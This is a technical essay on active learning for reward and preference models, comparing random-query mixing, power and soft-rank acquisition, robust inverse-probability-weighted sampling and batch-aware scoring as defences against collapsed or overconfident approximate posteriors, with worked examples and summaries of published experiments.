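In the two-direction example, the expected gain is 0.347 nats from the question about A and 0.805 from the one about B, so a random question gains 0.576 on average. With $e = 0.2$ and an accurate posterior, the mixed policy loses 0.046 of the 0.805 nats. With the wrong posterior, which leads the policy to choose A, mixing raises the expected gain from 0.347 to 0.392 nats.

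Here the defence loses as much when the posterior is right as it gains when the posterior is wrong, so for a single question it breaks even only if the posterior is wrong half the time. Changing $e$ doesn't affect the break-even point, because it multiplies the loss and the gain equally. A system that will ask only one question should therefore either trust the posterior completely or ignore it completely. A mixture is justified only if the system will ask many questions.

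### Over a run of questions

Suppose the approximation collapses B's variance to zero at every refit, so only random draws produce questions about B. With $e = 0.2$, one question in ten is about B. The table gives expected totals for this case and shows how much the same share of random questions worsens results when the posterior is exact.

| Answers | Cost if the posterior is right (nats) | Protection if B collapses (nats) | Break-even chance of a wrong posterior |
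|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.181 | 6% |
| 11 | 0.001 | 0.610 | 0.2% |
| 21 | under 0.001 | 0.944 | under 0.1% |

The efficiency lost to random queries nearly disappears because a policy using the exact posterior would query both directions anyway. If a random query covers A too early, the next targeted query covers B, so only the order changes. The protection grows because the first few answers about a neglected direction are far more informative than the twentieth answer about a familiar one.

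Random queries do well in this example because half of them are about B. If only 1% of the comparisons in the pool were informative about B, a policy with $e = 0.2$ would take 500 questions on average to reach the first useful one. The floor is $e$ times the random EIG, which can be tiny in a large pool of similar comparisons. *Asymptotic Theory of Information-Theoretic Experimental Design* (Paninski, 2005) describes a model neuron with a symmetric response curve for which the advantage of targeted questions over random ones grows without limit as the number of dimensions rises. Random queries are a poor defence in such cases, and they waste questions whenever the posterior is right.

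### Counting labels in the worst case

Suppose targeted questions provide no information, and random questions alone would reach some accuracy after $n$ answers. Only a fraction $e$ of the mixed policy's questions are random, so it needs about $n/e$ questions to reach the same accuracy. If instead the posterior is good, so that $m$ targeted answers would be enough, and the random questions provide no information, the mixed policy needs about $m/(1-e)$ questions.

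| Random share $e$ | Questions needed if the targeted ones are useless, relative to pure random | Questions needed if the random ones are useless, relative to pure targeted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 times | 1.11 times |
| 0.2 | 5 times | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |

Making 10% of the questions random adds few questions when the posterior is good, but in the worst case it takes 1,000 questions to match 100 purely random ones. An even split is the only share that limits the increase to a factor of two over both purely random and purely targeted querying. These factors are averages, because the number of random questions varies from run to run. With $e = 0.1$, collecting 100 random answers takes 1,000 questions on average, with a standard deviation of about 95. Strictly alternating random and targeted questions removes this variation.

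The argument assumes that extra answers never hurt. This assumption is usually safe with exact inference and a correct model, since more data reduce uncertainty on average. It can fail with an approximate posterior, because an extra answer may push the optimiser towards a worse solution. It can also fail if the model is misspecified, because a badly balanced set of answers can pull the fitted reward away from the best available one.

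### Which errors random actions can repair in a bandit

The main theory of forced exploration comes from Phan and colleagues, who studied Thompson sampling from an approximation $\hat p$ whose error stays below a constant in every round. They measured the error by the $\alpha$-divergence:

$$D_\alpha(p, \hat p) = \frac{1 - \int p(\theta)^{\alpha}\, \hat p(\theta)^{1-\alpha}\, d\theta}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

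The index $\alpha$ determines which errors in $\hat p$ count most. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the formula becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, p)$, the divergence used in variational inference. As it approaches 1, the formula becomes $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \hat p)$, which expectation propagation uses. An index of 0 or below mainly limits how much probability $\hat p$ puts where the exact posterior has little, and an index of 1 or above mainly limits how much of the exact posterior's probability $\hat p$ misses.

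Their first theorem covers $\alpha > 0$. Suppose arm 1 is better than arm 2. The approximate posterior is built from the exact one by dividing its density by some $r > 1$ wherever arm 1 is better and moving the freed probability to the region where arm 2 is better. At $\alpha = 1$ the resulting divergence is at most $\ln r$, so an $r$ close enough to 1 satisfies any positive limit on the divergence. But the sampler takes arm 1 with probability at most $1/r$ in every round, however strongly the data favour it. Under a limit of 0.01 nats, it can take arm 2 in 1% of rounds forever. If the gap between the arms is 0.1, this adds only 0.001 to the regret per round, but the amount never shrinks, so regret is linear. Random actions cannot help, because the learner already has the data it needs and the fault is in how it samples.

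The second theorem covers $\alpha < 1$ and gives the earlier worst case, in which the algorithm takes the worse arm in every round. Here $\hat p$ is the exact posterior restricted to the region where arm 2 is better. If the prior gives that region probability $z$, then $\mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, p) = \ln(1/z)$. Arm 2's rewards carry no information about the difference between the arms, so $z$ and the divergence stay constant. Limiting the divergence to 0.1 nats still allows this failure if the prior gives arm 2 a 90.5% chance of being better, and a limit of 0.7 nats allows it even if the prior is evenly split. When $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, both constructions are possible.

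This second failure comes from missing data, which random actions can supply. The third theorem applies when $\alpha \le 0$. In round $t$ the learner takes a uniformly random arm with probability $e_t$, and otherwise it samples from $\hat p$. If $e_t$ shrinks to zero but its sum over all rounds is infinite, regret grows more slowly than $T$, even if the permitted error is a very large constant. The proof has three steps:

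- Because the sum is infinite, the learner takes every arm infinitely often. Under regularity conditions, for example independent Gaussian priors and Gaussian rewards with known noise, the exact posterior then becomes certain which arm is best.
- With $\alpha \le 0$, the divergence would exceed any limit if $\hat p$ kept a constant probability on an arm that the exact posterior had ruled out. The approximation must therefore become certain too.
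- Because $e_t$ shrinks to zero, random rounds become a vanishing fraction of the total, and so does the reward they lose.

A share of $1/t$ meets both conditions, since it shrinks to zero and its sum grows like $\ln T$. A share of $1/t^2$ shrinks too quickly, producing an average of only 1.64 random actions over an infinite run. A constant share has an infinite sum but does not shrink to zero, so the learner keeps losing the same amount of reward per round.

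The second step can be very slow. The next table shows how often the sampler may still take the worse of two arms when the divergence is limited to 2 nats.

| Exact posterior probability that the worse arm is best | Highest chance of taking it if $\mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\Vert\, p) \le 2$ | Highest chance of taking it if $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, \hat p) \le 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 58% | 87% |
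| 1 in a million | 18% | 86% |
| 1 in a trillion | 8% | 86% |

In the middle column the chance goes to zero, as the theorem requires, but the approximation performs well only once the exact posterior is extremely confident. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and judging from these numbers, a useful one would probably be hard to obtain for a large constant error. In the right-hand column the chance never falls below 86%.

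### What forced exploration did in simulation

Phan and colleagues added random actions to their two-armed example, in which they had multiplied the posterior covariance by $4.5^2$ to widen it or by $0.3^2$ to narrow it. They chose a random action with probability $1/t$ in round $t$, which gives about five random actions in 100 rounds, and again averaged over 1,000 runs. Regret fell for the narrow posterior and for an ensemble of two models, but not for the wide posterior.

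They then tested the effects of choosing actions and collecting data separately. In one variant, the approximation chose actions using a posterior updated with data collected by exact Thompson sampling. In the other, exact sampling chose actions using a posterior updated with data collected by the approximation. For the wide posterior, the source of the data made no noticeable difference. For the narrow posterior, the approximation had much lower regret with data from exact sampling, while exact sampling with the approximation's data did little better than the approximation alone. This is the best evidence in the paper that an underdispersed posterior does damage by leading to poor data.

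The wide posterior here is a milder error than the approximation in the first theorem. Multiplying the covariance by a constant still lets the distribution narrow as answers arrive, so the excess exploration fades in the long run, although it still hurt performance within 100 rounds.

The larger test ran for 3,000 rounds with 50 arms, whose correlated mean rewards were drawn from the same prior that the algorithms used. The approximations were mean-field variational inference and an ensemble of five models. The random share in round $t$ was $50/t$, so the first 50 rounds were entirely random and roughly 200 later actions were too. Together these made up about 8% of the rounds, or about five random tries per arm. Forced exploration lowered regret for both methods.

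Random actions are not always necessary. Huang, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems*, argue that the third theorem's result comes mostly from forced exploration, not Thompson sampling. They instead assume that both directions of the Kullback-Leibler divergence stay below a constant for every arm. An algorithm that takes the arm with the highest upper quantile of its approximate posterior then has regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, without any random actions. They also show that bounding only one direction is not enough. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024), in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, extend this to rewards that are linear in known features. If two suitable $\alpha$-divergences are bounded, the regret of Thompson sampling grows at the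 same rate as under exact inference, though with larger constants.

The two-sided condition excludes some of the approximations for which a defence matters most. An ensemble of five reward functions gives zero probability to all others, so $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \hat p)$ is infinite. It is also infinite for a posterior that collapses B's variance to zero. A posterior whose standard deviations are all 0.3 times their correct values meets the condition, with divergences of 1.5 and 7.7 nats in the two-armed example. It still did badly over 100 rounds, which shows that a growth rate is of little help in predicting performance with a budget of a few hundred labels.

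### From regret to learning a reward

These theorems concern reward lost in a bandit, but a system that only has to learn a reward loses nothing by querying bad options. The first theorem therefore matters much less here. A sampler that chooses the worse arm too often has linear regret, but it may still collect good data, as the wide posterior did. The second theorem applies better, because a system that never queries B will not learn about B, whatever its objective.

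The recommended schedule transfers badly. In the third theorem the random share has to vanish so that the learner stops paying for bad actions, and a system that only learns has no such bill. In the two-direction example with B collapsing at every refit, a share of $1/t$ produces only about four questions about B in the first 1,000. The expected total is then 2.1 nats below what the exact policy would gather. Without any random queries it is 3.5 nats below, and with a fixed share of 0.2 it is 0.5 nats below. For a fixed share, the shortfall settles at

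$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{e(2-e)}$$

nats as answers accumulate, which is 0.83 for $e = 0.1$ and 0.14 for $e = 0.5$. With the vanishing share it keeps growing almost as fast as it does with no defence. A fixed share is therefore the better choice if the error recurs at every refit.

Paninski analysed information-maximising questions, assuming an exact posterior. He proved that, under smoothness and compactness conditions, always asking the most informative question leads to the true parameters and is, in the long run, at least as efficient as random asking, as measured by the determinant of the posterior covariance. Without those conditions, it can fail. In one of his examples there are two unknown thresholds, and the answers change abruptly at each. Because of the abrupt change, every answer about the left threshold removes a fixed amount of uncertainty, so a question about it is always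 more informative than one about the right. The policy therefore asks only about the left threshold and never identifies the right one, although random asking would identify both. Bradley-Terry answers change smoothly with the reward, so further questions about the same direction become less informative, and this failure does not arise in a model with a fixed, small number of parameters.

Paninski's other counterexample is closer to preference learning with a constant supply of new options. There are infinitely many items, each with its own unknown value. Once the system has learned something about one item, a new item is more informative, so the policy never returns to any item often enough to determine its value, even though information still accumulates at a steady rate. Paninski suggests also asking random questions, less often as time goes on. He expects this to restore convergence in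 many cases without slowing the long-run growth of information, but he does not prove the general result. His suggestion also concerns an exact posterior, where targeted questions eventually reach whatever remains uncertain, which does not happen with a collapsed posterior.

Random questions cannot make the approximation itself more accurate in either setting. They add information about B to the data, but an engineer who fits the final reward with the same method that collapsed B may not recover that information. They also don't correct a wrong model of how people answer.

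### Evidence from labelled data

The most direct test of mixing in a small share of random queries is in classification. Uncertainty sampling, which asks for the label of whichever example the current model is least sure about, sometimes does worse than random selection. Lu, Li and Lin (2023), in *A More Robust Baseline for Active Learning by Injecting Randomness*, mixed random choices into it and found that this fixed the failures while keeping the gains where uncertainty sampling already worked. Making 10% of the choices at random was enough to be competitive on many benchmark datasets. Their explanation is that uncertainty sampling collects an unrepresentative set of examples, and a few random ones reduce the resulting bias while adding only a little variance.

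In the worst case, a 10% share of random queries could have needed ten times as many labels as random selection. That it did well suggests the targeted labels in the failure cases were still useful and mainly lacked coverage. Uncertainty sampling is also easier to improve than EIG because it tends to select examples with noisy labels, a fault that BALD avoids. Some of the improvement may therefore come from correcting a poor score, which would not carry over to a system that uses EIG with a bad posterior.

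Mixing in random queries can also fail. *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* (2022) studied a rule that asks about the points closest to the classifier's decision boundary. Across the random shares tested, the mixed policy did worse than purely random selection. This held even when an oracle measured the distance to the boundary, so a better estimate of the boundary would not have solved the problem. With the oracle, the targeted choices do not depend on one another, so spreading random choices through the run is equivalent to starting with a larger random set. Because the rule itself picks less helpful examples than random selection does in this setting, mixing can reduce the loss, but eliminating it requires dropping the rule.

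*Chatbot Arena* (2024) gives an idea of how many extra votes random questions require when learning human preferences. On the Chatbot Arena website, people vote between replies from two language models. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 213,576 votes and simulated new ones from it. Estimating the matrix of win rates to a precision of 0.2 took 6,800 votes with random pairs and 4,400 with adaptively chosen pairs, so random pairs needed 54% more. Estimating the language models' scores to a precision of 0.3 took 17,200 votes with random pairs and 16,400 with adaptively chosen pairs, so random pairs needed 5% more.

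If each vote contributes a constant amount, a random vote was worth 65% of an adaptive one in the first case and 95% in the second. Making 10% of the queries random would then raise the number of votes needed from 4,400 to about 4,560 in the first case and from 16,400 to about 16,480 in the second. An even split between random and adaptive queries would need about 5,340 votes in the first case, 21% more than the adaptive policy. Random queries add relatively few votes here because random pairs are already fairly informative. That may not hold in a large pool of comparisons for a neural reward model.

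*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) mixes random and targeted questions in preference data and varies the random share, from purely uniform sampling to increasingly targeted policies. In one experiment to certify the best language model, the policy chose with probability 0.9 among pairs that included at least one model not yet confirmed or ruled out as the best, and otherwise drew any pair at random. Using votes alone, it certified a best model 52% of the time, compared with 38% under uniform sampling.

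A policy with a 10% random share can therefore still do clearly better than random pairs, at least for this aim. The comparison includes no fully targeted policy, so it doesn't show how much performance the random tenth gives up or what protection it provides. The random tenth is definitely useful in this design because it guarantees every pair some chance of selection without relying on a posterior. The estimator requires this because it weights each vote by one over the probability of having asked for it.

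## Setting the random share from the data

An engineer who fixes the random share before the first question has to guess how good the posterior will be. Two methods rely more on the data. In power acquisition, the amount of randomness depends on how far apart the scores are. Robust sampling, which comes from survey statistics, uses collected labels to estimate how reliable the scores are and moves towards uniform sampling when the scores are unreliable.

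### Sampling by a power of the score

Power acquisition draws query $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{s_i^a}{\sum_j s_j^a}$$

where $s_i$ is the query's estimated EIG and the engineer sets the exponent $a \ge 0$. At $a = 0$ every query is equally likely. As $a$ grows, the rule approaches greedy choice: a query with half the top score is half as likely as the top one at $a = 1$, and 256 times less likely at $a = 8$.

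Kirsch and Gal (2021), in *PowerEvaluationBALD*, proposed the rule for choosing many questions at once, where the highest-scoring ones are often nearly identical. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, then derived it from a model of how scores change. Each answer changes the scores, so a question's current score is only a noisy estimate of its score a few answers later. They model this by adding random noise $\epsilon_i$ to $\log s_i$ and picking the question with the highest result. The noise has a Gumbel distribution, with $P(\epsilon \le x) = \exp(-e^{-ax})$, so a smaller $a$ means a wider spread.

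To see why this gives the power rule, multiply every noisy log score by $a$, which leaves the order unchanged. The chance that query $i$ wins is the probability density of its result landing at $z$, times the chance that all the others fall below $z$, added up over every $z$:

$$P(i) = \int s_i^a e^{-z} \exp\Big(-e^{-z}\sum_j s_j^a\Big)\,dz = \frac{s_i^a}{\sum_j s_j^a}$$

Substituting $u = e^{-z}$ makes the integral elementary. Taking the ten highest noisy scores gives ten draws without replacement from the same rule, so the method adds about one line of code to ordinary BALD.

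In the two-direction example with $a = 1$ and an accurate posterior, the system asks about B 70% of the time and gains 0.667 nats on average, 17% less than the 0.805 it would gain by always choosing B. With the wrong posterior, which scores B at 0.112 nats, it asks about B 24% of the time. Its expected gain is then 0.458 nats, up from the 0.347 it would gain by always choosing the direction that posterior scores higher. The next table extends the example to three questions, with exact updates after the wrong initial posterior.

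| Answers | Cost if the posterior is right (nats) | Protection if it starts wrong (nats) | Break-even chance of a wrong posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.138 | 0.112 | 55% |
| 3 | 0.053 | 0.495 | 10% |

For one question, the power rule does slightly worse than a fixed random share. A fixed share of about 0.6 loses the same amount but recovers more (0.138 nats), because a random draw ignores the wrong scores while the power rule still uses them. Over three questions, the power rule does well for the same reason that random queries did.

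Power acquisition offers no protection, though, when the approximation repeatedly collapses B's variance to zero, the recurring error for which a defence is most useful. Zero raised to any positive power is zero, so the system never asks about B. A near-collapse is much less harmful. If every refit returns a variance of 0.001 for B, the system with $a = 1$ has a better than even chance of asking about B by the 37th question, instead of after 999 questions about A.

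Kirsch and colleagues also tried adding the noise elsewhere, and one of their variants closes the gap. Soft-rank acquisition uses only a query's position in the ranking, $r_i$, and draws it with probability proportional to $r_i^{-a}$. With $a = 1$ and a pool of 1,000 queries, even the lowest-ranked query keeps 13% of the chance it would have under uniform sampling, so the floor is the same as with a fixed random share of 0.13, however badly the posterior has collapsed. Softmax acquisition, another variant, draws queries with probability proportional to $e^{a s_i}$, which also leaves every query some chance. But the score $s_i$ of a yes-or-no question never exceeds 0.693 nats, so at $a = 1$ no question is more than twice as likely as another and the choice is close to uniform.

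The right exponent depends on the pool. In a pool of 1,000 comparisons, suppose ten have an EIG of 0.4 nats and the rest 0.02, all scored correctly. At $a = 1$, only 17% of the draws hit one of the ten, because there are 990 others, each with a small chance of being drawn. The expected gain is then 79% below the best. At $a = 2$, it is 19% below.

### PowerBALD in experiments

Power acquisition with BALD scores is called PowerBALD. Kirsch and colleagues tested it on Repeated-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which every image appears four times with a little added noise. Ordinary BALD, which picked the ten highest-scoring images in each round, wasted labels on copies. PowerBALD with exponent $a = 1$ clearly beat it and almost matched BatchBALD, which scores a whole batch jointly. With $a = 8$, PowerBALD did better than BatchBALD. Kirsch and Gal had already found that PowerBALD beat BatchBALD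 on a version with two copies of each digit, also with $a = 8$.

PowerBALD took 0.2 seconds to choose 10 images from a pool of 10,000, while BatchBALD took 566 seconds. When choosing 500 images, PowerBALD still took 0.2 seconds, but BatchBALD took more than eight hours. *Stochastic Batch Acquisition* (2023), the published version of the paper, examines when such slow methods are worth the extra computing time.

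Kirsch and colleagues also tested their premise that scores go out of date. They froze the BALD scores at 20 labelled digits and kept selecting by them. Accuracy kept up with selection by fresh scores until about 40 labels, then fell behind. When they froze the scores at 120 labels instead, the next 50 choices did as well as choices from fresh scores. So randomness should help most at the start, when the scores are changing fastest.

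They concluded that the noisy rules are never worse than taking the top scores and that $a = 1$ is a good default. Hu and Mussmann (2025), in *Myopic Bayesian Decision Theory for Batch Active Learning*, reached a different conclusion. They ran Bayesian logistic regression on 12 classification tasks, with five runs per task, an exponent of 1 and 400 posterior samples from a Markov chain. Counting the tasks on which one method's average final accuracy was higher than another's gives this:

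| Labels | PowerBALD above BALD | BALD above random | PowerBALD above random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at the start, then batches of 20 | 10 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| 500 at the start, then batches of 10 | 2 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

With few labels and large batches, PowerBALD usually beat random selection, which BALD usually failed to do. On one wildlife-camera task, it raised accuracy from 75.0% to 84.2%. In the same setting, though, it scored almost six points below BALD's 95.3% on a CIFAR-100 task. In the second setting, BALD beat PowerBALD on nine tasks, mostly by less than a point, and tied on one. BatchBALD, which was fast enough for 11 of these tasks, beat PowerBALD on 10. Hu and Mussmann argue that the right amount of noise differs between datasets because it depends on how much the high-scoring examples overlap, and that it is impractical to tune when the labels are collected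 only once.

Soft-rank acquisition looks like the better default in the reported results. It beat BALD on 11 of the 12 tasks in the first setting. In the second setting it lost on eight, but seven of those losses were by less than one point.

These experiments provide only limited evidence about bad posteriors. For logistic regression, a long enough Markov chain comes close to the exact posterior, so BALD probably failed with batches of 20 because the questions in each batch were redundant. The noise helped by reducing that redundancy. A system that asks one preference question at a time doesn't have redundant batches, so noise would mostly make it perform worse.

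The power rule is less random when the scores are far apart, but an overconfident posterior can produce scores that are far apart and wrong. No choice of exponent removes this problem, and it can't be detected from the scores alone, so predictions have to be compared with answers.

### Weighting answers by the chance of asking

Active inference does make that comparison. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, wanted to estimate one number about a population while buying few labels. For instance, an engineer might want to know how often people prefer one chatbot's reply to another's over 10,000 prompts, with money for 1,000 votes. A model $f(X_i)$ predicts the vote $Y_i$ on every prompt, and the engineer buys the actual vote with probability $\pi(X_i)$. With $\xi_i = 1$ for the votes bought and 0 for the rest, the estimate is

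$$\hat\theta = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \left( f(X_i) + \big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi(X_i)} \right)$$

The first term averages the predictions and the second corrects them. Dividing by the sampling probability is called inverse-probability weighting. A vote that had a 10% chance of being bought counts ten times, to stand in for the nine similar ones that the engineer skipped. Since $\xi_i/\pi(X_i)$ averages to 1, the estimate is unbiased even if the model is terrible. If $m(X)$ is the model's mean squared error on a prompt, the variance is

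$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac1n\left(\mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathbb{E}[m(X)] + \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{m(X)}{\pi(X)}\right]\right)$$

The best sampling probability $\pi$ for each prompt is proportional to the model's root mean squared error on that prompt. Zrnic and Candès found that sampling this way could save over 80% of the labels that classical methods need. But if $\pi$ is tiny where the model is wrong, the squared error is divided by a tiny number, and a few rare votes with huge weights dominate the estimate.

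For example, suppose the engineer's error scores split the prompts into two halves, with expected errors of 0.57 and 0.03. Sampling in proportion to these scores collects 19% of the votes in the first half and 1% in the second. The table gives the average of squared error divided by $\pi$, which is the part of the variance that depends on the sampling rule. In the last column, the scores are uninformative, and the mean squared error is 0.1 in both halves.

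| Sampling rule | Chance of buying a vote in each half | Scores right | Scores worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10%, 10% | 1.63 | 1.00 |
| Active | 19%, 1% | 0.90 | 5.26 |
| Halfway, linear path | 14.5%, 5.5% | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| Halfway, geometric path | 16.3%, 3.7% | 1.01 | 1.65 |

Active sampling cuts this part of the variance by 45% when the scores are right but multiplies it by more than five when they are worthless. The linear compromise keeps about two thirds of the reduction and limits the increase to 25%.

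### Choosing a point between active and uniform

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, use the data to choose a compromise between active and uniform sampling. They define a budget-preserving path, a continuous family of sampling rules $\pi^{(\rho)}$ that runs from the active rule $\pi$ at $\rho = 0$ to the uniform rule at $\rho = 1$. Every rule on the path collects the same expected number of labels. The linear path takes a weighted average of the two rules. The geometric path sets $\pi^{(\rho)} \propto \pi^{1-\rho}$, so robust sampling on this path is power acquisition with the exponent $1-\rho$ chosen from the data.

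Their Theorem 1 says what good selection achieves. Let $\rho^*$ be the point on the path with the lowest variance, and let the chosen $\hat\rho$ converge to $\rho^*$ as the population grows. Then the error $\sqrt n(\hat\theta - \theta^*)$ approaches a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2_{\rho^*}$, and

$$\sigma^2_{\rho^*} \le \min\{\sigma^2_{\text{active}},\ \sigma^2_{\text{uniform}}\}$$

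The inequality is immediate because both rules lie on the path. The theorem's substantive claim is that estimating $\rho$ does not increase the variance in the limit. The proofs also imply that even fairly poor scores are worth using, because on the linear path some departure from uniform sampling helps whenever the sampling probability is positively correlated with the model's squared error.

To find $\hat\rho$, Li and colleagues fit a second model, $\hat e^2(X)$, to the squared errors on labels already collected, and search for the $\rho$ that minimises the average of $\hat e^2/\pi^{(\rho)}$. However, if the active rule is itself proportional to $\hat e$, the search always returns $\rho = 0$, because the same estimates are used to build the rule and to evaluate it. Much the same problem arises when a reward posterior is used both to choose queries and to evaluate them.

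Their remedy is to assume that the error estimates may be wrong and prepare for the worst case within limits:

$$\rho_{\text{robust}} = \arg\min_\rho\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le c}\ \sum_i w_i(\rho)\,\big(\hat e_i^2 + \epsilon_i\big)$$

Here $w_i(\rho)$ is the weight on label $i$, one over its sampling probability, and $\epsilon_i$ is the possible error in its estimated squared error $\hat e_i^2$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the inner maximum adds a penalty of $c\sqrt{\sum_i w_i(\rho)^2}$, which is large when some probabilities are tiny and smallest under uniform sampling. Setting $c = 0$ means trusting the estimates completely, and a very large $c$ means ignoring them. In the two-halves example on the linear path, allowing the squared errors to be off by 0.01 (as a root mean square) moves $\rho$ from 0 to about 0.28, and allowing 0.05 moves it to about 0.56. Li and colleagues set $c$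 by cross-validation.

Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference*, use a simpler safeguard, keeping 30% of the sampling uniform throughout so that no label's weight exceeds 3.3 times its weight under uniform sampling. They estimate quantities defined on pairs of separately labelled items, as in ranking. The two labels' weights multiply, so the limit for a pair is about 11 times its weight under uniform sampling. They suggest robust sampling as a way to tune the 30% share.

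### Surveys, census data and language-model annotations

Li and colleagues measured performance by effective sample size, here the number of uniformly sampled labels that would give the same variance. They averaged each experiment over 500 trials. In the survey and census experiments that tested the worst-case rule, they first collected every label during a "burn-in" period, used those labels to fit $\hat e$, and counted them against the budget.

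The first task was to estimate approval of Joe Biden's political messaging from a Pew Research Center survey taken after the 2020 US election. With little burn-in data, active sampling had much higher variance than uniform sampling, and it did better only as the burn-in grew. The robust rule was at least as good as both at every burn-in size. Its $\rho$ started close to the value for uniform sampling and fell as the error estimates improved. Of three paths, the geometric one worked best, although in the two-halves example it gives less protection than the linear path at the same $\rho$.

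The experiment on 2019 California census data estimated the relationship between age and income, controlling for sex. The robust rule again beat both alternatives at every burn-in size, while the performance of plain active sampling depended heavily on the quality of $\hat e$.

The third group of tasks most closely resembles how engineers now collect preference labels. GPT-4o annotated texts for political leaning, politeness and misinformation and gave a confidence level for each answer. The active rule collected human labels where that confidence was low. Language models are often overconfident, which leads to very small sampling probabilities and unstable estimates. Li and colleagues describe the robust rule as "essentially never worse" than either alternative on these tasks, and sometimes far better.

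A synthetic test puts numbers on the trade. The error estimate was 0.5 in a region where the error averaged 1, and 2.5 where it averaged 2. With 1,400 labels out of 7,000, the effective sample sizes were:

| Rule | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 1,400 |
| Active | 1,213 |
| Robust, one limit for all errors | 1,491 |
| Robust, perturbing only the underestimated region | 1,495 |

Knowing where the estimates were too low improved precision only as much as four more labels would have, so a single limit seems good enough here. The size of the limit matters more. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen constraint set can leave the sampling too close to uniform or too far from it.

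### How far "never worse than uniform" reaches

Li and colleagues state that robust sampling is never worse than uniform sampling. The theorem supports this only in the limit of a large population, and only if $\hat e^2$ converges to the true squared error and the sampling probabilities stay above a positive floor. If the error model makes the same mistake at every refit, $\hat e^2$ does not converge to the true squared error.

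The worst-case version doesn't fill this gap. It minimises the largest variance that the constraint set allows, which can differ from the variance under the true errors. In the two-halves example, suppose the scores are worthless and $c$ is just large enough for the constraint set to contain the true errors. On the linear path the method then picks $\rho \approx 0.78$, and the part of the variance it controls is 4% higher than under uniform sampling. This loss is small compared with the 426% of plain active sampling, and "rarely much worse" would be a fair summary of both the theory and the experiments.

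A bigger reservation for preference learning is that the guarantee concerns a population quantity. If only 1% of the prompts involve formality, it hardly affects the average vote, so a rule designed for the average should collect few labels on it. But a reward model used for training still has to get formality right. Zrnic and Candès say that their aim is statistical inference, not training a good predictor.

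The theory applies most directly to a linear reward, because fitting one to Bradley-Terry answers is logistic regression, which the theory covers. Even then, the guarantee holds for only one chosen coefficient at a time. For example, a sampling rule tuned to match or beat uniform sampling when estimating the weight on length could do worse than uniform sampling when estimating the weight on formality.

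### Random labels as a check on the posterior

Reward learners can borrow the correction term in the estimator, whatever they do with the rest. If $f(X_i)$ is the predicted probability that a person picks the first option, then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi(X_i)}$$

is an unbiased estimate of how far the predictions are off on average over the pool. The system has to fix each prediction before it sees the answer, and every comparison needs a known, nonzero chance of selection. Purely greedy querying fails the second condition, because the comparisons it neglects have no chance at all, and those are where a collapsed posterior does its damage. With uniformly random questions the weights are equal, and the check reduces to comparing the average prediction with the average answer.

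Measuring the gap takes a fair number of answers. With 100 answers to random questions, the standard error of the gap can be as large as 0.05 for a calibrated model, so only a gap of about ten percentage points or more would be distinguishable from noise. At a 10% random share, collecting those 100 answers takes about 1,000 questions in all.

The overall average can also hide the fault. Suppose the approximation has collapsed B's variance around zero, so the model predicts 50% for every comparison that differs only in formality. If the more formal reply appears first half the time, the first reply wins half the time, and the model looks calibrated. Counting how often the person picks the more formal reply reveals the error. If that rate is 80%, 25 answers put it three standard errors from the predicted 50%.

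Calibrated predictions don't guarantee a correct EIG either. In the earlier example, where two reward functions predicted 90% and 10%, the comparison had an EIG of 0.368 nats. A collapsed posterior under which every reward function predicts 50% makes the same average prediction but gives an EIG of zero. Because one answer per comparison can't distinguish these posteriors, the same comparison has to be asked twice. The first posterior predicts that the two answers agree 82% of the time and the second predicts 50%, provided the person doesn't just remember the first answer.

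The check compares predictions with real people's answers, so it can detect misspecification as well as approximation error, but it doesn't distinguish between them. The result also depends on who answers. In the earlier crowd, whose two halves had opposite preferences, two answers from annotators drawn at random agree only half the time, as they would if everyone were indifferent. Two answers from the same annotator agree 82% of the time, which shows that the indifference in the fitted reward doesn't describe any of the people who answered.

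## Requiring diverse queries

Random queries reach neglected directions only by chance, but a system can deliberately spread its questions by refusing to ask several similar ones. Researchers use "diversity" for two ways of doing this, which protect against different problems. Joint scoring estimates how much the system would learn from a whole batch of answers. This discourages repeated questions, but the estimates depend entirely on the posterior. Geometric diversity uses distances between questions in a feature space, which errors in the posterior do not change.

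### Scoring a batch as a whole

A system that picks the ten questions with the highest BALD scores is in effect adding up ten separate EIGs. Two near copies of one question both count in full, although the second answer mostly repeats the first. In *BatchBALD*, Kirsch and colleagues replaced the sum with the information that all the answers carry together:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q_1,\dots,q_b) = H[y_1,\dots,y_b] - \sum_{i=1}^{b}\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,H[y_i \mid \theta]$$

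The subtracted term is a plain sum because the answers are independent once the reward is known. The first term is the joint entropy of the answers. If two answers tend to agree, the first helps predict the second, so their joint entropy is smaller than the sum of their separate entropies. The joint EIG is therefore never larger than the sum of the BALD scores.

Searching every possible batch is infeasible, so the method starts with an empty batch and repeatedly adds the question that raises the joint EIG most. Kirsch and colleagues proved that a batch built this way has at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the EIG of the best batch, the same guarantee as Krause and Guestrin's. The guarantee applies to EIG computed under the system's posterior, even if that posterior is wrong.

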